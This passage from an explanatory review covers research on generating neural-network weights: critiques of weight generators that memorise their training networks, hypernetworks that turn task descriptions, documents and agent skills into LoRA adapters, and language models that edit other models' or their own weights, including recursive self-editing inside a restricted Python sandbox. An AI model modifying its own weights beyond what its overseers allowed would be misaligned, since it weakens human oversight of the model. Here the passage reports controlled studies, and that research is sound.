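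*Generative Modeling of Weights* (Zeng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such systems produce anything new. It examined p-diff, G.pt and two other generators: Hyper-Representations, which makes image classifiers, and HyperDiffusion, which makes small networks that each encode a three-dimensional shape. Three of the four people who wrote this critique had also worked on p-diff.

For each generated network, they looked for the closest one in the training collection. HyperDiffusion's training networks were all more than 50 units apart, yet 94.4% of its generated networks lay within 10 units of one of them. The shapes these generated networks represented were also nearly identical to those of their closest training networks. The networks from G.pt and Hyper-Representations were also closer to a training network than training networks were to each other.

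Networks with similar weights can still behave differently, so Zeng and colleagues also compared the classifiers' mistakes. They measured the overlap between two networks as the number of test images both got wrong divided by the number at least one got wrong. If two networks each make 100 mistakes and share 60 of them, the overlap is 60/140, or 0.43. An inaccurate network can easily have a low overlap, so they also compared accuracy. As a baseline, they added random noise to training networks until the overlap was about as low as for the generated networks. For G.pt and Hyper-Representations, the noisy networks were often at least as accurate as the generated ones. A similar test on shapes found no significant difference between HyperDiffusion and adding noise.

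P-diff did do better than the noise, and its networks were more accurate than the checkpoints it was trained on. But the weights it generated clustered around the average of those checkpoints. When Zeng and colleagues averaged sixteen checkpoints, they got about the same accuracy and overlap as p-diff. Researchers already knew that averaging several fine-tuned versions of one model tends to improve it.

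The problem persisted with shorter training, larger or smaller generators, and added noise. It also persisted when the generator was shown the same networks with their neurons in a different order. HyperDiffusion no longer produced recognisable shapes after Zeng and colleagues added just one reordered copy of each network to its training data.

A generator can produce good networks by copying the ones it was trained on, but whoever trained it already had the originals. To replace training, it would have to produce networks that nobody has trained.

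### A generator that respects the symmetry

Zeng and colleagues suggested building the symmetry into the generator, and Piven, Eitan and colleagues (2026) did so in *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation*. Their generator represents a network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and weights as connections, and interchangeable neurons in a layer carry the same label. Reordering the neurons in the input reorders the output in the same way and changes nothing else, a property called permutation equivariance.

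The generator uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. Training draws a list of random numbers w₀ and a trained network w₁, picks a point between them,

w_t = (1 − t)w₀ + t w₁, with t between 0 and 1,

and teaches the generator to predict the direction w₁ − w₀ from that point. To make a new network, the generator starts from random numbers and follows its own predictions in small steps.

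Piven and colleagues trained it on 50,000 small CIFAR-10 classifiers, each from its own random start. The generated classifiers averaged 75.3% accuracy, against 79.6% for the originals. P-diff, trained on the same collection, scored 10%, the same as guessing. To check for copying, the team matched up the neurons and compared each generated network with its nearest neighbour in the collection. The similarity was 0.63, where 1 means identical apart from overall size. The originals averaged 0.61 among themselves, and copies with added noise scored 0.995. Memorisation can therefore be avoided, at least for small networks. However, the method needed 50,000 training runs, and the classifiers it generated were slightly less accurate than the originals.

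Other experiments in the same work come closer to being useful. One generator, trained on networks for twenty tabular datasets, also produced networks with hidden layers half as wide or one and a half times as wide as any original. Average accuracy was 78.96% for the narrow networks and 82.35% for the wide ones, compared with 83.15% for the originals. Another generator was trained on classifiers that predict income in either California or Puerto Rico. At settings between the two, it produced single networks that did about as well across both places as a pair of specialist networks used together, though no network in the collection had been trained on both. Neither experiment tested the generator on a new task. The generator receives only an identifier for each task, and Piven and colleagues leave unseen tasks and large models to future work.

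### Starting point or substitute

The broadest case for generating weights comes from Wang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Position*. They argue that trained networks are a type of data, like text or images, and that researchers should routinely learn to sample from them. The public repository Hugging Face alone holds more than a million. The aim is a model of the probability

p(W | A, C, R),

where W stands for the weights, A for the architecture, C for the task or user, and R for the way in which the example networks were trained. GHN-3 varies A for a fixed task, and p-diff keeps everything fixed and varies only W.

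Their best example of generating a complete network is RPG, which two of the three, Kai Wang and Zhangyang Wang, developed with others. RPG produces image classifiers of up to about 200 million weights. One of these, generated in under 90 seconds, comes within a few tenths of a percentage point of the accuracy that ordinary training reaches on ImageNet. But as Piven and colleagues point out, RPG learned from checkpoints saved while fine-tuning models that were already trained, so the compute-heavy training came before RPG began. Zeng and colleagues did not test RPG, so it is unclear whether it does more than p-diff's averaging.

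Wang and colleagues accept the evidence of memorisation, and want every new generator compared with simple copying and averaging. They also concede that most generated networks only match those produced by well-tuned training, that generating weights for unfamiliar architectures is unsolved, and that nobody can yet generate a complete frontier AI model. For frontier models, the shortage of examples may be as serious an obstacle as the models' size. Piven and colleagues used thousands of independently trained networks for each task, and no company is going to train thousands of frontier language models from scratch to provide examples for a generator.

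On this evidence, machines can generate a useful starting point for training, or more networks of a kind that people have already trained many times. They have not replaced the training of a large new model. Wang and colleagues think replacing it is the wrong standard, because generated weights could be useful much sooner wherever people repeatedly make small changes to an existing model. In all their examples with large language models, the generator produces only an adapter, and the underlying model's billions of weights still come from gradient descent.

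## Hypernetworks that write adapters for language models

The usual adapter for language models is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix W:

W′ = W + ΔW, where ΔW = BA.

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so the adapter has 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer. This difference decides whether a hypernetwork is feasible. A last layer that receives 512 numbers needs 512 × 16.8 million = 8.6 billion parameters to output W, which is more than many complete language models have. It needs only 34 million to output A and B.

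In a rank-1 adapter, A might be the row (1, −1) and B the column (2, 3). For the input (5, 1), A gives 5 − 1 = 4, and the adapter adds 4 × (2, 3) = (8, 12) to the layer's output. For the input (3, 3), A gives 0, so the adapter adds nothing. Each row of A measures one feature of the input, and the matching column of B determines what the layer adds in response. A rank-8 adapter has eight such pairs. In practice, a constant multiplies BA to set the adapter's overall strength.

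Gradient descent usually finds A and B from examples of the new task, so each task needs its own dataset and training run. A hypernetwork could produce A and B in one pass.

### From a task description to an adapter

*Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) generated adapters from written task descriptions, using an older type of adapter that inserts small extra layers. *Task-Agnostic Low-Rank Adapters for Unseen English Dialects* (2023) generated LoRA adapters from a list of a dialect's features. *Text-to-LoRA* (2025), by Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues at Sakana AI in Tokyo, combined the two approaches by generating LoRA adapters from written descriptions.

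The main experiments adapt Mistral-7B, an open language model with about seven billion weights. A text encoder turns a description of the task into a vector. The hypernetwork takes this vector and two learned labels, one for the layer and one for the type of matrix (query or value), and outputs A and B for that matrix. It processes all the layers in one batch. The complete adapter has 3.4 million numbers, and the largest version of the hypernetwork has 55 million parameters.

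Charakorn and colleagues trained the hypernetwork in two ways. The first was to reconstruct existing adapters, with the difference between the generated and trained numbers as the loss. With nine adapters, one for each of nine benchmarks, the reconstructions averaged about the same score as the originals, 73.3%. With up to 479 adapters, they kept only around 65% of the originals' performance. The hypernetwork trained this way also failed on new tasks. Separate training runs may end in different places, so two related tasks can have adapters with very different numbers, which leaves the hypernetwork no regular pattern to learn.

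The second way was to train on the tasks themselves, sending the error in the language model's answers back through the generated adapter, much as GHN-2's training did with whole image classifiers. Any adapter that works is acceptable, so related tasks can get related adapters. The training set had 479 tasks with 128 descriptions each. On eight benchmarks outside the training set, the average scores were:

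| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B alone | 60.0 |
| With the task description in the prompt | 65.8 |
| With three worked examples in the prompt | 66.5 |
| One adapter trained on all 479 tasks | 71.9 |
| Text-to-LoRA, largest version | 73.9 |
| A separate adapter trained on each benchmark | 75.8 |

Text-to-LoRA beat the prompt by eight points and the plain model by 13.9. The single shared adapter, the same for every task, beat the plain model by 11.9, so most of the gain doesn't depend on generating adapters. Generating a different adapter for each description added the other two points. The smallest version of the hypernetwork scored 71.6, slightly below the shared adapter.

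The small gap between Text-to-LoRA and the task-specific adapters is also misleading. On two benchmarks, PIQA and Winogrande, the task-specific adapters did worse than the shared one, which Charakorn and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Without those two benchmarks, the task-specific adapters average 80.9 and Text-to-LoRA averages 74.2. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, the task-specific adapter scored 92.6 and Text-to-LoRA scored 66.5. A task's description evidently leaves out much of what a model can learn from examples of the task. Training on more tasks did improve results on unfamiliar ones, so 479 training tasks may be too few.

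### From a document to an adapter

A document contains more of what the model needs than a task description does. The obvious way to supply it is to put it in the prompt, but the model then has to keep the keys and values of every word in memory while it answers. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) tried to replace the document in the prompt with an adapter.

They trained the hypernetwork to imitate the same language model with the document in front of it. For a document c, a question x and an answer y, the loss is

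KL( p(y | x, c) ‖ p(y | x; adapter made from c) ),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. Researchers had already used this loss to train a separate adapter for each document, a method called context distillation. Doc-to-LoRA trains one hypernetwork on many documents, then applies it to new ones without any further training.

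To make an adapter, the system runs the document through the frozen language model. At every layer, eight learned queries attend to the model's internal vectors for all the words. Each query produces one row of A and one column of B, so the output is the same size regardless of the document's length. For long documents, the system makes an adapter for each chunk and adds their effects, which increases the rank.

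On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, Doc-to-LoRA with Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, reached 82.5% of the score the model gets with the text in its prompt. On DROP, where the answers require counting or arithmetic with facts from the passage, it reached about 65% of the corresponding score. In another test, the model had to retrieve a four-digit number hidden in irrelevant text. Retrieval stayed nearly perfect up to about 40,000 tokens, although the base model can read only 8,000 and the hypernetwork had seen at most 256 at a time in training for this test. With a text of 128,000 tokens, the ordinary prompt took over 12 GB of additional memory and the adapter less than 50 MB, though accuracy had begun to decline at that length.

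Generating an adapter is also fast. On questions that combine facts from several documents, Doc-to-LoRA reached 86% of the in-prompt score after a 0.2-second update. Context distillation with 25 practice questions reached 75% after nearly eight minutes. Distillation reached 90% when it could train on the test question itself, but that took 40 seconds per question. Charakorn and colleagues suggest that the hypernetwork benefits from training on varied questions across millions of documents.

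*SHINE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a hypernetwork with no large output layer. It appends 148 learned "memory" vectors to the document and runs the language model over both. At each layer of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, the resulting memory vectors contain 148 × 4,096 = 606,208 numbers, exactly the number of entries in a rank-8 adapter for all of that layer's matrices. A small transformer lets the memory vectors from different layers exchange information, and SHINE then cuts the result into the adapter's A and B matrices. In the first phase of training, on six billion tokens, the language model had to reproduce a text using only the adapter generated from it. In the second phase, it had to answer questions.

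The table compares adapters with prompts. The Doc-to-LoRA row gives recall, the share of the correct answer's words that the model produced. The other rows give F1, which also penalises extra words.

| System and test | Without the text | Text in an adapter | Text in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA, SQuAD | 18.5 | 74.0 | 88.6 |
| SHINE, conversations about a passage | 23.2 | 55.6 | 69.4 |
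| SHINE, SQuAD | 22.0 | 63.6 | 86.8 |
| SHINE, SQuAD with other passages added, about 2,000 tokens | 22.0 | 37.5 | 84.9 |

SHINE made an adapter for the conversations in 0.3 seconds, and generating the answers then took 11.0 seconds instead of 14.2. Fine-tuning an adapter on five practice conversations per passage took 29.3 seconds and scored only 33.0.

SHINE beat a model that read the text in its prompt on a few tests. It scored 60.2 against 48.7 on one set of questions that require combining several documents. But Liu and colleagues had trained the hypernetwork to produce the expected answers to questions, and the model reading the prompt had not been trained this way. The adapter may therefore have helped with the form of the answers as well as their content. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Encode Once, Answer Many* that their newer generator outperforms earlier ones but still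 does worse than a model that reads the text.

### Skills and corrections

An agent is a language model that acts in several steps, observing the result of each action before choosing the next. Developers often give agents "skills", written instructions for a type of task, and the model has to reread them at every step. *LatentSkill* (2026) uses SHINE's architecture to turn each skill into an adapter. In ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent explores through text, the agent succeeded 74.3% of the time in familiar types of room with the adapter, compared with 52.9% with the skill in the prompt.

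The hypernetwork had learned from recordings of a stronger model, OpenAI's o3, carrying out the same kinds of task. Those recordings can't fully explain the 74.3% result, because fine-tuning all of the language model's weights on them, with the skill still in the prompt, gave only 53.6%. However, 74.3% was the best result among nine settings of the adapter's strength on those same tasks, so the result in unfamiliar rooms, 69.4% against 56.0%, is the safer measure. *Parametric Skills* (2026) trains a similar hypernetwork to convert skills into adapters.

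*vSFT* (Wen, Chen et al., 2026) used a hypernetwork to correct an agent between attempts. When the agent fails, a supervisor, which can be the same language model, writes what went wrong and what to do instead. The hypernetwork converts these notes into a new adapter, and the agent tries again, up to ten times. With Qwen3-4B as both agent and supervisor, the average success rate in ALFWorld was 92.7%. Reflexion, an earlier method that puts such notes in the prompt, reached 78.8% with the same number of attempts. The first attempt with an adapter succeeded only 64.7% of the time, so most of the improvement came from the corrections. ALFWorld reliably signals when an attempt has failed, which the procedure requires, but many real tasks don't.

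### Where generated adapters fail

A hypernetwork can fail almost completely on material unlike its training data. When Wen and colleagues used the published Doc-to-LoRA hypernetwork without further training, their agent's success rate was close to zero, although the hypernetwork could turn documents into usable adapters. SHINE does worse on longer passages for a similar reason, since its training texts had at most 1,150 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained a version on texts of up to 18,000 tokens, but it scored only 32.7 on one long-document test, compared with 27.0 without the text and 55.9 with the text in the prompt. Hypernetworks sometimes transfer better, as when *LatentSkill* raised the score on a simulated shopping site from 10.3 to 23.9 out of 100 without any recordings of shopping. Putting the written skill in the prompt lowered the score to 6.7.

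The wording of the input also matters. When *LatentSkill* paraphrased the skills, the adapters' success rate in ALFWorld fell from 74.3% to 67.9%. With the skills in the prompt instead, it fell less, from 52.9% to 50.7%. Removing the formatting made no difference to the adapters, and even with paraphrased skills they did much better than the prompt.

An adapter can also conflict with what the base model already knows. If a document names a company's new director, the adapter has to overcome the old name in the frozen weights. Liu and colleagues cite an analysis of such conflicts by Cheng, Shi and Li, described in its title as "a magnitude account" of the failures. Making every adapter stronger can reduce performance. In *LatentSkill*'s strength tests, the success rate in familiar rooms peaked when adapters were scaled to 0.6 times their generated size. At 1.2 times, it was 22.9%, about half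 the 43.6% the model achieved with no adapter.

Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) found a more basic problem when they tried to combine adapters in *Latent Merger*. They made adapters for 500 SQuAD passages and measured how similar the adapters' directions were, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Fine-tuned adapters for different passages averaged between 0.001 and 0.025, while Doc-to-LoRA's averaged 0.144 and SHINE's averaged 0.888. SHINE's adapters were also more than twenty times as large as the fine-tuned ones.

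Suppose each adapter is the sum of a part common to all documents and a part specific to its own document, with the specific parts unrelated to one another and to the common part. Under this simplification, the figure of 0.888 would mean that the common part makes up about 89% of the adapter's squared length and the specific part about 11%. The common part might contain something like "answer from the stored passage". Zhong and colleagues likewise found that document-specific content is concentrated in a small part of their generated adapters.

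Averaging ten such adapters would preserve the common part but shrink each document's own part to a tenth. Adding them without dividing would keep the documents' parts at full size and make the common part ten times too strong. The results fit this picture. When Yang and colleagues added five SHINE adapters together, the score was zero. Averaging was less destructive, but the score still fell quickly as they merged more documents. These are F1 scores on SQuAD:

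| Documents in one adapter | SHINE, averaged weights | SHINE, Latent Merger | Doc-to-LoRA, averaged weights | Doc-to-LoRA, Latent Merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no merging) | 56.8 | 56.8 | 66.8 | 66.8 |
| 2 | 44.6 | 50.2 | 48.5 | 50.7 |
| 5 | 29.3 | 39.8 | 22.0 | 29.8 |
| 10 | 23.6 | 30.2 | 15.5 | 21.0 |

Their own method, Latent Merger, combines the documents earlier. It averages the hypernetwork's internal vectors, adds a learned correction, and then generates a single adapter. This helps, but with ten documents most of the benefit is still lost. For comparison, Liu and colleagues measured 22.0 on SQuAD for the same Qwen model given no text. The main experiments merge only generated adapters, so they don't show that fine-tuned adapters would combine better.

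Merging works better when the adapters contain similar lessons. Wen and colleagues merged the corrections from many ALFWorld tasks into one adapter, which improved the agent's first attempts at other tasks. Averaging keeps what the adapters have in common, which helps with general habits but harms recall of facts that appear in only one document.

### New ability or cheaper storage

For documents, the hypernetwork mainly stores what the model could already do from a prompt in a form that is faster to use and takes less memory. Doc-to-LoRA is trained to do this, since its loss is lowest when the adapter exactly reproduces the behaviour of the model reading the text. The user gives up some accuracy for faster answers and much lower memory use, which is worthwhile when people ask many questions about one document. The hidden-number test uses texts longer than the base model can read at once,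 but that model's limit of 8,000 tokens is short by current standards.

In one experiment, Charakorn and colleagues used Doc-to-LoRA to pass information about pictures to a text-only model. A model that can process images took in each picture, and the hypernetwork turned that model's internal vectors into an adapter for the text-only model. The text-only model then chose the right label out of ten for 75% of the pictures, although the hypernetwork had not been trained on images. This looks more like a new ability, but the image model recognised the objects and the hypernetwork only passed on the result.

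The case for a new ability is stronger with agents, although these hypernetworks also learn by imitation. *LatentSkill* trains on recordings of o3, and vSFT on successful attempts by an agent that had its instructions and notes in the prompt. Even so, both methods improved performance more than putting the same kind of written advice in a prompt did. But their models were small, and small models often fail to follow instructions in their prompts. In Wen and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-14B with the notes in its prompt succeeded 93.5% of the time, slightly more often than Qwen3-4B with generated adapters. So the adapters made a small model about as good at using advice as a larger one. That is a real gain for the small model, but it doesn't show that hypernetworks can improve the best models beyond what they can already do with a good prompt.

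These systems also do not yet provide the long-term memory that GPT-4 and GPT-5 lacked in the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues. An adapter can outlast a conversation, but Yang and colleagues' results suggest that one adapter of fixed size cannot store even ten short passages well. A model that read something new every day would need a growing library of adapters and a way to pick the right one for each question, just as existing search systems already store documents and pick the relevant ones.

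## Language models that edit weights by reasoning

A hypernetwork that writes adapters needs long training before it produces anything useful. A general-purpose language model can instead examine another network's weights in a Python session, run tests and change the weights. Rikiya Takehi, Omar Khattab and two colleagues named this weight-space programming in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, an MIT blog post of 2 November 2026. They used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to change 131,072 of the roughly 800 million weights (about 0.016%) in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model from Alibaba. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Several groups soon published follow-up work, all of it in recent preprints, so the results below are provisional.

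### The repetition fault

Astra had access to Qwen's weights, a Python environment and practice problems, but no gradients. Qwen kept repeating the same passages of reasoning, and 93% of its answers hit the limit of 32,768 tokens, according to the Russian news report *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* ("Like gene editing for neural networks", 2026). Astra traced the repetition to one direction in layers 15 and 19 and corrected it, after which the share fell to 33.1%. Inc. Russia reports that the successful session took about 20.3 hours.

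A direction here is a pattern in the vector of numbers that a layer outputs. One way to find it is to average the model's internal vectors over answers that loop, subtract the average over answers that finish, and scale the difference to length 1. If the result is u, the edit weakens what a matrix W writes along u by a fraction α:

W → W − α u uᵀ W.

Suppose u = (0.6, 0.8) and the layer's output is (5, 5). The part along u has length 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Removing all of it (α = 1) subtracts 7u = (4.2, 5.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). With α = 0.05, the output becomes (4.79, 4.72). The edit is a rank-1 adapter, with −αu as its column and uᵀW as its row, but it needs no training.

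Most of the gain came from letting Qwen finish its answers. Only about 7% of them finished before the edit, so the score could hardly have been much higher than 7.9%. Afterwards about 67% finished. If all the unfinished answers count as wrong, about 72% of the finished ones were right, so Qwen could evidently do much of this mathematics already. The same explanation fits its gains on GSM8K, a set of school word problems (from 13.8% to 67.1%), and on IFEval, a test of following instructions (from 21% to 62.3%). Takehi and colleagues also tried the method on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, and found no significant improvement in mathematics. Its ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause that an edit could remove.

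The post also reports that Astra could identify what some small networks do from their weights, including which video game a network plays. Astra wrote other game-playing networks from scratch, including a Go player with 1.5 million weights. But it could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic (inclined to flatter the user), and succeeded only when it could inspect their attention patterns.

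It is unclear how much understanding these results reflect. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) tested a language model that could see a network's weights but could not run code or the network itself. It concludes that the model read the weights mostly through local arithmetic and prior expectations, and warns that a useful edit may come from search instead of understanding. The Oxford researcher Fazl Barez told Hindustan Times that Astra's abilities probably emerged only because its training included earlier experiments in which people did the same thing.

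### Repeating the search

Ling, Zhong and colleagues applied the published edit themselves, and Qwen scored 49.5% on MATH-500, so the result holds up in other hands. Whether Astra can reliably find such edits is another matter. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, ran 16 new searches with Astra as the editor, on the same 0.8-billion-parameter model and on a version with nine billion parameters. Each search could run the edited model up to 50 times and carry out up to 300 analyses in Python. Astra chose the final weights from practice results and was free to keep the original ones. These are the test scores for the 14 main searches, in per cent:

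| Test | 0.8B, original | 0.8B, edited | 9B, original | 9B, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8.4 | 37.8 | 97.7 | 97.4* |
| IFEval (instructions) | 21.4 | 58.1 | 89.3 | 91.1 |
| SciBench (science problems) | 1.4 | 18.5 | 72.5 | 75.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 25.3 | 29.7 | 80.1 | 81.1* |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 34.2 | 35.1* | 82.9 | 82.2* |
| MedXpertQA (medicine) | 10.6 | 10.8* | 34.6 | 33.5* |
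| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

\* Astra discarded this edit and kept the original weights.

All the large gains came on tests where the small model started very low. Scores on general knowledge and medicine hardly changed. The edit made for mathematics also raised the small model's SciBench score to 21.5%, higher than the edit made for SciBench did. We would expect this if both edits mainly repaired a general fault.

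Two more searches on MATH-500 with the small model gained 27.3 and 5.0 points, compared with 29.5 for the first. The best edit changed 1,023 numbers and the worst changed more than a million. All three edits changed the same matrix in layer 23, but the MIT edit changed layers 15 and 19, so edits in several different places seem able to interrupt the loops. For the larger model, practice results predicted test results poorly. One edit gained 29.7 points on its practice problems in mathematics but lost 0.35 on the test.

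### A model that edits its own weights

Astra is far larger than the models it edited. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) instead let Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, edit its own weights. The editing session starts with a diagnosis of how the model fails on practice math problems. At each turn, the model either writes Python code that can read or replace weights, answers practice problems with or without its current edit, or reads its own internal vectors. It can run itself up to 20 times and execute code up to 200 times.

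The Python environment disables gradients and blocks any code that computes them or runs an optimiser. It also rejects edits that only rescale a whole matrix, since these could act like changing how randomly the model picks its words. The edits apply only to the version under test, and the model making them stays unchanged throughout the session.

To judge an edit, Fan and colleagues used a paired test, in which the original and edited models answer the same problems with the same random seeds. For problem i, let dᵢ be the share of correct answers with the edit minus the share without it. The estimated effect is the average over all m problems,

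δ = (1/m) Σ dᵢ.

If the original model solves a problem on three of eight attempts and the edited model solves it on five, that problem contributes +0.25. Comparing the two models problem by problem keeps differences in difficulty from obscuring a small effect.

In one session, the diagnosis showed that 80.5% of answers ran out of tokens, although 96% of the finished ones were correct. The model first tried to weaken a "length" direction in a late layer, which corrected one wrong answer but made six right ones wrong. It dropped that edit, used 40 answers to measure the direction again in layer 8, and removed 5% of it there. Accuracy on 490 unseen problems, with eight answers each, rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

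As a safeguard, Fan and colleagues then had the system test each edit once on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit or withdraw it. In eight such sessions, the model withdrew five times. The edit from session 2 raised accuracy to 61.3%, and the one from session 8 raised it to 63.8%, a gain of 6.6 points. The session 8 edit only added 0.5 to a number in each linear-attention layer that helps set how quickly the layer's memory fades. Fewer answers then ran out of tokens, so some of the benefit depends on the limit of 16,384 tokens.

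Each of the eight sessions starts from the original weights. Session 8's edit therefore replaced the one from session 2 and did not build on it, so the gains of 4.0 and 6.6 points cannot be added together. Fan and colleagues describe accuracy as only rising over the sessions, but the rising order is weak evidence of progress, because three edits of different quality would appear in that order by chance one time in six.

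The smaller models in the same family failed. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, and 90% of its code did not run. The 4B and 9B models added random noise to their weights. The 4B model withdrew its edits at the end, while the 9B model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, though each smaller model had only one session on its own weights.

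They also tested whether the 27B model could repair a damaged copy of itself. They overwrote eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with noise 200 times as large as the normal spread of its weights, which reduced accuracy to zero. The undamaged model did the editing, but it could measure only the copy, and its only information about the damage was that some values were corrupt. After several failed attempts, it compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the median and found that the largest in layer 30 was 1,397 times the median. It then capped the extreme values in that matrix and in 19 others.

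The repaired copy scored 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the intact model. Capping only the damaged matrix would have given 55.0%, so the 19 unnecessary changes lowered the score by 22 points. The repair also raised the copy's accuracy on six image benchmarks from 7.3% to 70.2%, or 83% of the intact model's accuracy, although the session had not involved images. But weaker noise had not broken the model, so Fan and colleagues had to use damage strong enough to stand out in simple statistics.

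### When the edited model makes the next edit

Gains could accumulate if each session started from the weights the previous one produced. The edited model might also become better at editing weights, the possibility that interests people who expect AI to improve itself recursively.

Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-WSP*, tested this with Qwen3.5-0.8B, which is smaller than any of the models that failed in Fan and colleagues' sessions. They gave it a much easier task. The model picks one or two items from a list of its weight matrices and vectors, sees some statistics, and fills in a form that describes an edit, such as multiplying a block of weights by a number. A fixed program tries the edit on practice questions and keeps it if the number of correct answers rises enough. The edited model then proposes the next edit.

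The best run that started from the original weights raised GSM8K accuracy from 11.8% to 61.0%. On MATH-500, the best such run raised accuracy from 7.0% to 24.7%, and one that changed only 16 numbers reached 24.2%. These were the best of many runs. Runs that the team had marked in advance for testing gained an average of 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH-500.

The model's reasons for its edits were often nonsense. One read, in full, "The cost of one chair is $11." In the edit behind the 61.0% result, the model copied the number −1.979 from the statistics it had just read, then multiplied one set of weights by it and added it to another. Its explanation was that someone had mistakenly multiplied the weights by this number, but undoing that would have required dividing. Of the model's 11,580 proposals, 69% were invalid, mostly because they repeated an earlier edit or rescaled a whole matrix.

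Even the choice of layer came largely from the order in which the form listed the layers. When the list was in layer order, 62% of valid edits fell in the first layer. When the list was shuffled, only 2.9% did, and the best GSM8K result was 31.9% instead of 61.0%. The first layer happens to contain numbers that control how quickly its memory fades, and Fan and colleagues' best edit changed the same kind of number.

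Ling and colleagues ran two controls with the shuffled list. In the first, random edits filtered by the same program reached 32.8% on GSM8K, about the same as the model's own edits. On MATH-500, random search found nothing within the same budget, while the model reached 17.3%, so its proposals were sometimes better than chance. The second control tested recursion by having the original model propose every edit, while the edits still accumulated in the model that solved the problems. On average this worked about as well, so there was no clear sign that an edited model had become a better editor.

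Continuing for longer helped a few runs, but typical runs made little further progress. After eight more rounds with the ordered list, the best GSM8K model from the shuffled list rose from 31.9% to 62.2%, barely above what the ordered list achieved from the original weights. On MATH-500, the best result rose to 28.4% after four extra rounds and 32.2% after twelve.

*Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) uses a more capable editor, Qwen3.8-27B, which can write programs that compute an edit from its own right and wrong answers. In each generation, eight independent sessions produce one edit each. The system tests the edits on 500 hidden problems, merges the best one into the weights if it improves the score, and has the resulting model write the next eight. Over the first four generations, the score on the hidden problems rose from 73.95% to 75.15%, 75.65%, 75.75% and then 76.45%. The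 fifth generation brought no gain.

Each generation selected the best of eight edits using the same 500 problems, which favours edits that happen to suit those problems. On 500 other problems not used for selection, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%. With four answers per problem, that is 29 more correct answers out of 2,000. Fan and colleagues collected almost twice as many answers for their first edit, and its gain of 1.1 points was only just statistically significant. The gains also did not grow from one generation to the next, as would be expected if each edit made the model noticeably better at editing.

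### Compared with fine-tuning

Most of these experiments compare an edited model with the same model before editing, but the practical alternative to editing is ordinary training. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) gave editing and training the same 16 examples of a simple task, such as naming a country's capital or adding 7 to a number. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, which got almost nothing right without examples but averaged 89.3% over six tasks with the 16 examples in its prompt.

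Four frontier models served as editors, and four kinds of gradient-based training, including LoRA, served as the comparison. The trained models averaged between 86.5% and 88.2%. The editors did about as well or slightly better when they finished, but sometimes they ran out of turns:

| Editor | Finished runs only | All runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 88.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.5% |
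| Gemini 4 Argon | 93.0% | 87.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 92.6% |

The editors also had an unfair advantage, because they already knew the capitals and the French words. They wrote extra examples into their code, and some of these examples were in the hidden test. When Skianis and Likas restricted them to the original 16 examples, Gemini averaged 85.8% and Astra 81.0%, both below the trained models. But this knowledge is useful when nobody has labelled any data. Given a description of the task and 16 inputs without answers, Gemini wrote the answers itself, and its finished edits reached 94%.

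In many of the edits, the editor measured how the examples in a prompt shift the model's internal vector, then stored that shift in a few hidden neurons that switch on when they detect the format of the question. Claude Fable 5.1 typically changed 8,512 numbers, whereas full fine-tuning changes all 494 million. But when Skianis and Likas worded the question differently, the accuracy of Fable's edits fell to 13%. A rank-1 change found by gradient descent kept 48%, and examples in the prompt kept 89%. Showing the editors four wordings in advance raised the average across them from 32% to 78%, but the edits were much larger and less accurate on the original wording.

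### Whether the editor is a hypernetwork

Astra is a neural network that, by the end of a session, has given another network new weights that work without Astra. On a loose reading of the definition, this makes Astra a hypernetwork, and even puts it in the narrower class whose output can be saved and used separately.

The loose reading, however, is too broad. It would include *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), in which a language model writes its own training data and settings, and fine-tuning then changes the weights. It would also include a language model that merely started a training script, since that too causes new weights to exist. Astra's case is somewhere in between, because it writes a program that computes the numbers. The small model in Self-WSP comes closer to the definition, because it directly specifies the weights and usually the numbers.

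*Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) distinguishes the method from Schmidhuber's fast weight programmers partly on the ground that the written network receives no gradient training. The main network of an ordinary hypernetwork doesn't receive any either, so that can't be the whole difference. How the network that writes the weights learned to do so matters more. In *End-to-End Synthesis of Neural Programs in Weight Space*, by Li, Xu and colleagues, a network receives a prime number p and outputs the weights of a second network that adds numbers modulo p. Gradients from the second network's errors flow back into the first, as in the one-weight example of a training step. Astra receives no such signal, and its own weights stay the same whether an edit succeeds or fails.

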